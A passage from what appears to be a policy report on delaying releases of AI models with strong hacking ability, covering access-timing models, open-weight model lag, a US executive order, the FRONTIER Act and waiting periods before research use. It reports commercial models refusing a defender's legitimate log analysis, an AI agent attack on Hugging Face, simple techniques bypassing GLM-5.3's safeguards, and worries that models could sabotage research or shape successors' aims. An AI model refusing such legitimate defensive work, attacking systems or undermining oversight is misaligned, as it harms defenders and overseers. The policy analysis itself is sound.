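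This is weaker support than it sounds, because five copies of one model with the same evidence will probably make the same mistakes. Their disagreement therefore likely understates the real uncertainty. The estimates for writing and testing patches matter most. If Mythos Preview gave the defender only a 20% weekly chance of finishing the tests, rather than the 37% the panel estimated, the average patch would take about 12.5 weeks. The head start would still help the defender, but an attacker with the older model would now be ready first.

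Two simplifying assumptions also affect the results. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses and so cares only about doing damage. This overstates the harm, because real criminals have expenses and would attack less often. The game also assumes full observation, so the defender can see how far the attacker has got with each flaw and patch the most urgent one first. Real defenders rarely have this information, so the model understates the harm here. Landolt and colleagues argue that early access would remain the best policy without full observation, because the protection comes from the capability gap, not secrecy. That is plausible for the ranking of the policies, but the best length for the delay could still change.

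### Who finds a substitute first

The attacker in that game waits patiently for the window to close. In Commey's model, attackers look for a substitute in the meantime. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. The developer chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, in which it hosts the model and decides who may use it;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by the release of open weights;
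- immediate release of open weights with safeguards switched on;
- immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the same chance of finding a substitute on each day that they still lack one. If they find substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years and the chance of still having nothing after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). The rates of separate routes add up, so if theft would take four years on average (a rate of 0.25) and a rival's release two years (0.5), the combined rate is 0.75 and the average wait is 16 months. Defenders without official access also look for substitutes, at their own rate.

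Commey then adds up the time that each group can expect to have the capability while the developer restricts it, counting later years for less. With a discount rate *ρ*, the total is:

*λ* / (*ρ* × (*λ* + *ρ*))

This expression always rises with *λ*, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. In the paper's example, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95, a wait of almost 13 months, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, a wait of about 17 months. With a discount rate of 0.35, the attackers get 2.09 discounted years with the capability and the defenders get 1.90.

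There is some evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders when they are responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running on its own machines. Commey rightly treats this as a single incident that cannot establish how often such refusals happen. The team also found a substitute quickly.

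Smaller organisations may find it harder. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3, which a state agency can afford more easily than a small hospital. But defenders can also pay to use an open-weight model hosted by someone else. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long hacking exercise cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices and $85 with Opus 4.6. So attackers may not always substitute faster than defenders, and nobody has measured how fast either group does it.

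Even where they do, the developer should not necessarily release the model. At Commey's rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. If both find the model equally useful, an immediate release would therefore add more to defenders' capability than to these attackers'. But it would also give nearly the whole capability at once to opportunistic attackers, who have little skill and would hardly look for a substitute.

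The argument that delay favours attackers is therefore strong against withholding a model from a foreign intelligence service that already has an equally capable one, but weak against restrictions that keep a powerful tool from thousands of amateurs. Safeguards matter for the same reason. An expert can remove them from an open-weight model, but Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model only 13% less useful to defenders.

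The best policy in the model depends heavily on such assumptions. With the illustrative values, it is early access for 1.72 years, but the calculation allowed no more than two years, so Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, open weights with safeguards ranked first 44% of the time, early access 31%, controlled access 18% and minimally restricted weights 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access ranked first 32% of the time with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones.

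### The chance that protection comes first

In Commey's model, early access helps a defender only if the defender has its protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the general release at time *τ*.

Suppose that a selected defender deploys its protection at a random time, at a rate of *μ* a year. The chance that it does so in a very short interval d*t* around time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*) d*t*. The chance that the attacker still has no substitute by then is e^(−*λt*). The defender succeeds if both are true, so we multiply the two and add up the results for every moment until the general release:

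∫₀^*τ* *μ* e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*t*) d*t* = *μ*/(*μ*+*λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*))

This matches Proposition 5 of the paper. The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the general release.

If *λ* = 0.95, the paper's baseline, and we assume defenders need two months on average (*μ* = 6), a 30-day window has a 38% chance of success and a 90-day window has a 71% chance. The chance can't exceed 6/6.95, or 86%, however long the window, because the attacker sometimes finds a substitute first.

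Two months is optimistic. It is close to the 63-day average that Landolt and colleagues use for repairs, but Commey's own baseline is *μ* = 2.5, an average of almost five months, and the widest range in the paper stops at 5. The attacker's average wait of more than a year may also be too long. The formula gives these results for slower defenders and faster attackers:

| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to a substitute | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | No limit |
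|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.6 months | 38% | 71% | 84% | 86% |
| 2 months | 5 months | 36% | 62% | 70% | 71% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 18% | 42% | 59% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 5 months | 17% | 36% | 46% | 51% |

A 30-day window's chance of success changes little with the attacker's speed, but slow deployment by defenders halves it. In the last row, extending the window from 90 to 180 days raises the chance from 36% to 46%. Keeping the window at 90 days and helping defenders deploy in two months raises it to 62%. For many defenders, money and staff for patching would help more than another three months of delay, which fits what happened to open-source maintainers during Project Glasswing.

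The formula describes one typical defender. For a large group of similar defenders, the percentage is the share expected to be protected in time. The formula does not account for failed patches or leaks from the selected organisations.

### How far open-weight models trail

Thefts are hard to date, but the release dates of open-weight models are public. The first close substitute for Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. So the weights were due in late August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

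The two weeks seem to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in Anthropic's simulated tests. If amateurs can use those techniques, the release resembles Commey's minimally restricted policy more than the safeguarded one.

GLM-5.3 is a closer substitute on some tasks than on others. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete only three of 13 multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

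Kimi K3, released a month earlier, had an even more uneven record. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It used none of them to gain full control of the program, while the best closed models did so with 20 on average. Yet in one of ten attempts, it completed the simulated attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish.

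Researchers usually express an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. The American testing centre CAISI (2026) estimated this lag for Z.ai's models, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI averaged the general lag over several releases. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares benchmark scores on 3 December.

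| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
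| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Benchmark scores | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Benchmark scores | 177 days |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend. AISI did find a trend with its own tests, which put the lag in hacking at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

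By these figures, delaying a hacking capability is useful for at most roughly four to seven months, after which attackers can download an equally capable model. Patches have to be ready even earlier, because users need time to install them. At Landolt's rate of nine weeks for full installation, a patch would have had to be ready by late June to protect everyone before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Defenders therefore had less than three months from Anthropic's announcement to find the flaw, write the patch and test it.

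Commey's constant rate suits thefts better than model releases, which are more predictable. Suppose a substitute always arrived exactly 150 days after the start and defenders needed two months on average. A 90-day window would succeed 77% of the time and a 150-day window 92% of the time, and a one-year window would succeed no more often than the 150-day window.

However, the measured lag may be too short to use as a guide. It is measured from the closed model's release, but a deployment delay starts earlier, when the developer learns what the model can do. Amodei dates the start of Mythos's delay to February, about six months before GLM-5.3. Rivals also can't distil a model they can't query, so a restricted model might keep its lead longer than the models in the table.

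Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that the time for restricting such models had passed. That was premature as far as attackers who depend on open weights were concerned, because GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and Kimi K3 was too in July. The argument became much stronger at the end of August.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Amodei sets a similar limit on slowing down AI development as a whole. Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

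### Where the models disagree

Landolt and colleagues' 168-day delay, counted from Anthropic's announcement in April, would have ended on 22 September, more than three weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due. During those weeks, the attacker in their model would still have been using the equivalent of Opus 4.6, but a real attacker could have switched to GLM-5.3. Their model cannot represent this because it includes only one developer, and Commey's model is more realistic on this point.

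The papers also differ on the effect of releasing the AI model to everyone. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a single defender looks after all the flaws, so giving that defender the model early covers everything, and a general release helps the attacker more. Commey assumes that selected defenders reach only about half as much software as an open release would, because independent maintainers know their own code and work on software that the selected defenders would never examine. If there are many such maintainers and they are productive, an immediate release can be the better policy. Glasswing reached only a tiny share of the organisations that Anthropic thinks will need such tools, so limited coverage is a serious problem for Landolt and colleagues' game.

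They also expect developers to err in different directions. Landolt and colleagues note that a developer that loses out by waiting may choose a shorter delay than is best for society. Commey points out that a company selling controlled access earns money from the restriction whether or not it improves safety, and may keep it for too long. Either incentive could have applied to Anthropic, which lost part of its lead but also charged its partners a high price.

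To test the two models, researchers would need to know when each Glasswing partner received access, when it released each patch and when users installed it. These dates would give a measured value for *μ*. Mosk's data are too imprecise to confirm or rule out the one-fifth drop in attacks that Landolt and colleagues predict. The arrival of GLM-5.3 offers another test. If the head start worked, attacks that began after August should have risen less for software whose makers had used Mythos than for similar software whose makers had not.

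An experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests a change to the first model. In October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. Landolt and colleagues' game assumes that an attacker can start working backwards from a patch only when users can start installing it, but open-source projects often give attackers an earlier start.

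*λ* will be harder to measure because spies and criminals do not disclose when they have obtained a substitute. The release of a comparable open-weight model at least gives the latest date by which they could have one. Commey also wants providers to record how often their safeguards block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception. Companies could start keeping those records now, and an auditor could check them.

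Commey suggests tying the end of early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, and reviewing the decision whenever a new foreign model appears. This makes more sense than a fixed number of days, since the right number depends on two rates that nobody knows in advance. But a developer in a hurry could declare a vague milestone met, and one slow maintainer could delay everyone else. A workable rule would probably need an outside check on the milestones and a final date that could be moved earlier if a substitute arrives.

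## The United States: 30 days of government access before release

The US government has tried a fixed maximum delay instead of milestones. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers whose models are very good at hacking to give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before other organisations get the models. Developers can decline. Anthropic and a group of House members have each since proposed binding rules that would let the government stop a dangerous release.

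### What the order asks for

The state laws define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, but the order defines one by its hacking ability. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that is poor at hacking isn't covered, even if it is large or could help someone make a pathogen. Developers can't know before training whether a model will be covered, so the order lets them ask the government about models still under development.

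After the government's 30 days, the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order sets no minimum period and no standard that a model must meet. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

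Unlike a developer, the agencies have secret intelligence on foreign hackers, and in 30 days they could test whether the model would help with methods those hackers already use. They would still learn nothing about how customers will use it. The NSA, which breaks into foreign systems, would also be among the first outside users of a new hacking tool. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models but leaves the details to a later framework.

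### From 90 days to 30

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. One would reportedly have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. They argued that a longer review would slow product releases (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*). Trump was due to sign on 21 May but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, attributes the change to reported calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

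Most defenders outside government, like the public, have to wait while the government has early access. Under the May draft, a power company might have waited 90 days for its turn as a trusted partner. Cutting that window to 30 days is better for the company, provided that trusted partners then get enough time with the model before the public does. Where defenders have access from the start, the same cut would normally leave far fewer of them protected in time.

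The order sets no limit on that second stage, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. Anthropic announced early access to Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks before it released a public model of the same class. With 30 days of government access first, the total would have been 93 days. The review adds less delay if the developer runs its own tests at the same time. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to include the review in their release schedules.

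### A framework that the public cannot read

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews. In late July, it was unclear to Hess (2026) which models it would cover and whether participation would really be voluntary (*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

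The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, and that secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on officials and companies to tell them which models were reviewed and whether the review changed anything.

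More is known about an older, separate set of voluntary agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI also tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, which the order leaves out. By May, all five major American developers had agreed to give CAISI early access, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That count doesn't show how many assessments led a developer to fix or delay a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

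### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without using the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic argued that it had to switch off both models for everyone, including Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days.

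The department relaxed the controls at the end of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved.

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (2026), published during the ban, calls this a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the officials who run it. It adds that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. If so, the limit didn't last long, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

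The government's treatment of Mythos 5 can fairly be called "licensing," but it did not result from the order. The framework did not exist yet, and the Commerce Department acted under a different power. Still, any developer deciding in August whether to volunteer for a review knew what had happened to Anthropic. Levi and colleagues also warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or trusted-partner status.

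### Anthropic's proposal: tests and a power to block

In June, Anthropic published its own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that transparency laws are no longer enough and that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Amodei's essay of the same title compares the plan to aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical tests before it carries passengers.

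The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. A government agency could run the tests, as could private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Two parts of the plan are less definite than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Amodei describes outsiders testing the models, but in its summary Anthropic asks for an independent evaluator to review the company's own evaluations and risk reports. A reviewer may miss a danger that the company never tested for. The phrase "block or deter" could also cover the threat of a fine after release, which is much weaker than requiring approval first. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve.

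### The FRONTIER Act: audits and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July, is closer to the Illinois law. Under the bill, a developer's duties grow with its size. A developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The revenue threshold is low enough to cover a start-up that trains models with investors' money, which the Illinois law would not cover.

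The bill also fixes several weaknesses of the state laws:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit simply by promising very little.
- The definition of catastrophic risk includes helping someone to build a cyber weapon. California's appears to exclude attacks that a person directs.
- Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.
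- The maximum penalty is $1 million a day for as long as a violation continues, rather than $1 million in total for a first violation.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge both whether the company had kept its promises and whether its precautions were adequate, including for internal use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

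The standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A model that brings $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster passes if the chance of the disaster is below 5%. But nobody has a reliable way to tell a 2% chance from a 10% one. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

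Developers would not need approval before release. As in California, they could publish their risk assessment on the day they launched the model. The government could intervene only through an emergency order from the Secretary, suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

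| | Executive order | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a secret score for hacking | Those trained with over 10^25 operations, if the company has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Those trained with over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies |
| Who checks | Federal agencies | An independent evaluator | A yearly auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
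| Can the government stop a release? | Not under the order | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Binding? | No | Yes, if enacted | Yes, if enacted |

OpenAI supports only part of the bill. In September its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the company could support the independent verifiers, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which cites Politico. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal requirement for outside reviews. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also reports that OpenAI backs the audit measure.

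Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and records no further step by early September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They would also have to defend the bill's ban on states imposing their own duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk, including audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that the ban would prevent a patchwork of state rules. But the bill doesn't delay the start of the ban, and it gives developers a year to hire their first federal auditor, so Illinois's audits could end months before federal ones began. Anthropic opposes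 overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. The FRONTIER Act probably isn't, because it requires no tests before release.

### Could a president require approval?

Critics of the order say a review without consequences may achieve little. The Congressional Research Service lists ways the review could fail, such as a major developer declining to take part or 30 days being too short to find the danger. A developer could also learn of a serious problem on day 29 and release the model on day 31. The warning could become evidence in a lawsuit against the developer, but nothing in the order would stop the release.

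To go further, the government would almost certainly need a new law. Agencies get their powers from statutes, and under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, Congress must clearly authorise powers of great economic and political importance. Anthropic acknowledges that the power it wants goes beyond current law. Export controls are a poor substitute because they restrict foreigners, so a company that could check its users' nationality might keep serving Americans, however dangerous the model was. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises AI companies to consider such checks.

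Even a new law might face a free-speech challenge, since developers could argue that requiring a licence to publish a model is a form of censorship. In cases about films, the Supreme Court has allowed licensing before publication only if the decision is quick, a court can review it promptly and the censor carries the burden of proof. Model weights may get less protection than published code or research, because people run them rather than read them. A law that required approval would still be more likely to survive a challenge if it set short deadlines.

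### Favouritism and the cost to newcomers

The Fable ban is also a reason to worry about giving the government more power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because of his ties to the company. This doesn't prove that the Fable ban was political, but when the standards are secret, a company can't show that the government treated it differently from its rivals.

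A law could make favouritism harder. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases only because of the four risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act is more specific. It would require an emergency order to include its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. The Act would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might avoid this limit by giving another reason for the restriction.

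These protections have a gap early on, when a company may need them most. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A ban like the 19-day Fable ban could therefore begin and end before a court reviewed it. The test for an order is also looser than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests, because the bill defines such a risk as a "present or impending" one. A Secretary could argue that any material risk that exists today is "present".

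Approval rules may also help established companies. A company with several products on sale can wait three months for a review more easily than a newcomer with only one, and a classified process may require staff with security clearances. Anthropic would gain from this, which is a reason to look closely at its proposal. The cost of the audits is a weaker objection, since even several million dollars a year is less than 1% of the $1 billion spending threshold in Anthropic's proposal.

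High thresholds protect newcomers but can become outdated. In its framework document, Anthropic (2026) expects that developers may need less computing power over time to train a dangerous model, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them.

### Is a law too slow?

The order's one clear advantage was speed. Officials finished a framework about two months after Trump signed it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one, and the first report could take another six months. Even if the first licence came as soon as the rules were finished, the first report could arrive about two years after the Act passed. Only the emergency power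 could be available at once.

Amodei concedes that Congress can take several years to act and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, which is why Anthropic previously asked only for transparency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This suggests that Congress is more likely to require audits than to create a general power to block releases.

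Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it would not write any test into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing licensed verifiers could improve their methods as the technology changes. That would help keep the rules current, but the first verifiers still need methods that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan for a federal framework for relying on audits and risk evaluations whose methods do not yet exist.

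The voluntary reviews could help develop those methods. If the agencies recorded how long each review took, what they found and what the developer changed, Congress would have evidence for choosing a legal deadline. Congress could get those records in confidence even if the benchmark had to stay secret.

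## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

The 30 days of government access in Trump's order delay a model's release to customers but don't stop the developer's own staff from using it. Most delays before general release also allow this internal use. The imagined developer whose model could find software flaws gave it to its engineers on 5 April and to the public on 15 September. In the five months between, the engineers could have used the model to build its successor.

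This matters more as models do a larger share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index. When AI models help build better models, which then do the same, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. A company far enough into this process could have built two or three more models by the time the public received the first.

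Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested the opposite arrangement in a June post quoted by Willison (2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. Howard, who doesn't want to slow self-improvement down, argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That is wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. But Howard is right that delaying only a model's release gives the leading company a research tool its competitors lack.

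### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work during that time, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

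Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An expert agency could extend the period. The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that this proposal also exempts safety work.

Besides slowing self-improvement, a wait gives staff time to test a model before it can influence the next one. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worries about models becoming able to sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* counts postponing this as an advantage of keeping new models out of AI research. Two weeks is a short time for such tests, though. METR's researchers were still correcting basic mistakes on their third visit to OpenAI, even though they were investigating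 an attack that had already happened.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

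Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it postponed some launches because its safeguards were too weak. The company also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called these "costly delays". Because the pause on releases depends on better filters rather than a fixed date, it resembles the milestones that Commey recommends, except that Anthropic decides for itself when it has met them.

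### How many generations fit into a year

Suppose that a developer takes *b* days to build each model with the help of the previous one, then waits *w* days before using the new model for research. The number of generations it completes in a year is:

365 / (*b* + *w*)

| Wait before research use | Generations a year if each takes 30 days to build | Generations a year if each takes 180 days to build |
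|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 1.4 |

If a model takes 30 days to build, a 14-day wait cuts the number of generations per year by about a third, and a 90-day wait cuts it by three quarters. If a model takes 180 days, none of these waits removes a full generation per year. A waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if AI starts to build its successors quickly. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid should also expect the rule to slow developers very little.

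The table assumes that nothing else advances during the wait, as does Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss of control by 84 days.

During a waiting period, researchers would keep working with the previous model, so their research would be delayed by less than the full wait. If each new model makes research 30% faster than the last, the work they do in a 60-day wait would have taken about 46 days with the new model, so they lose about 14 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30 days.

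Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. On Häggström's count of generations, there would be six 60-day waits, totaling 360 days, so research that continued during the waits would recover about two thirds of that time.

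Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Wait, applied to each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they roughly agree with Gould and Bostock's partly because both sets come from the same forecasting model. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes, "generously", that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a developer could weaken it by making many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait.

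The AI Futures Project would prefer a much longer wait. It has suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. Another option is limiting how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a cap of 15% of a company's computing, starting in January 2027, would provide about a year of extra time. Their example of a company without a cap uses 64%. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period helps more in the long run. Amodei prefers to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

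### Six weeks of delay, or two to three days?

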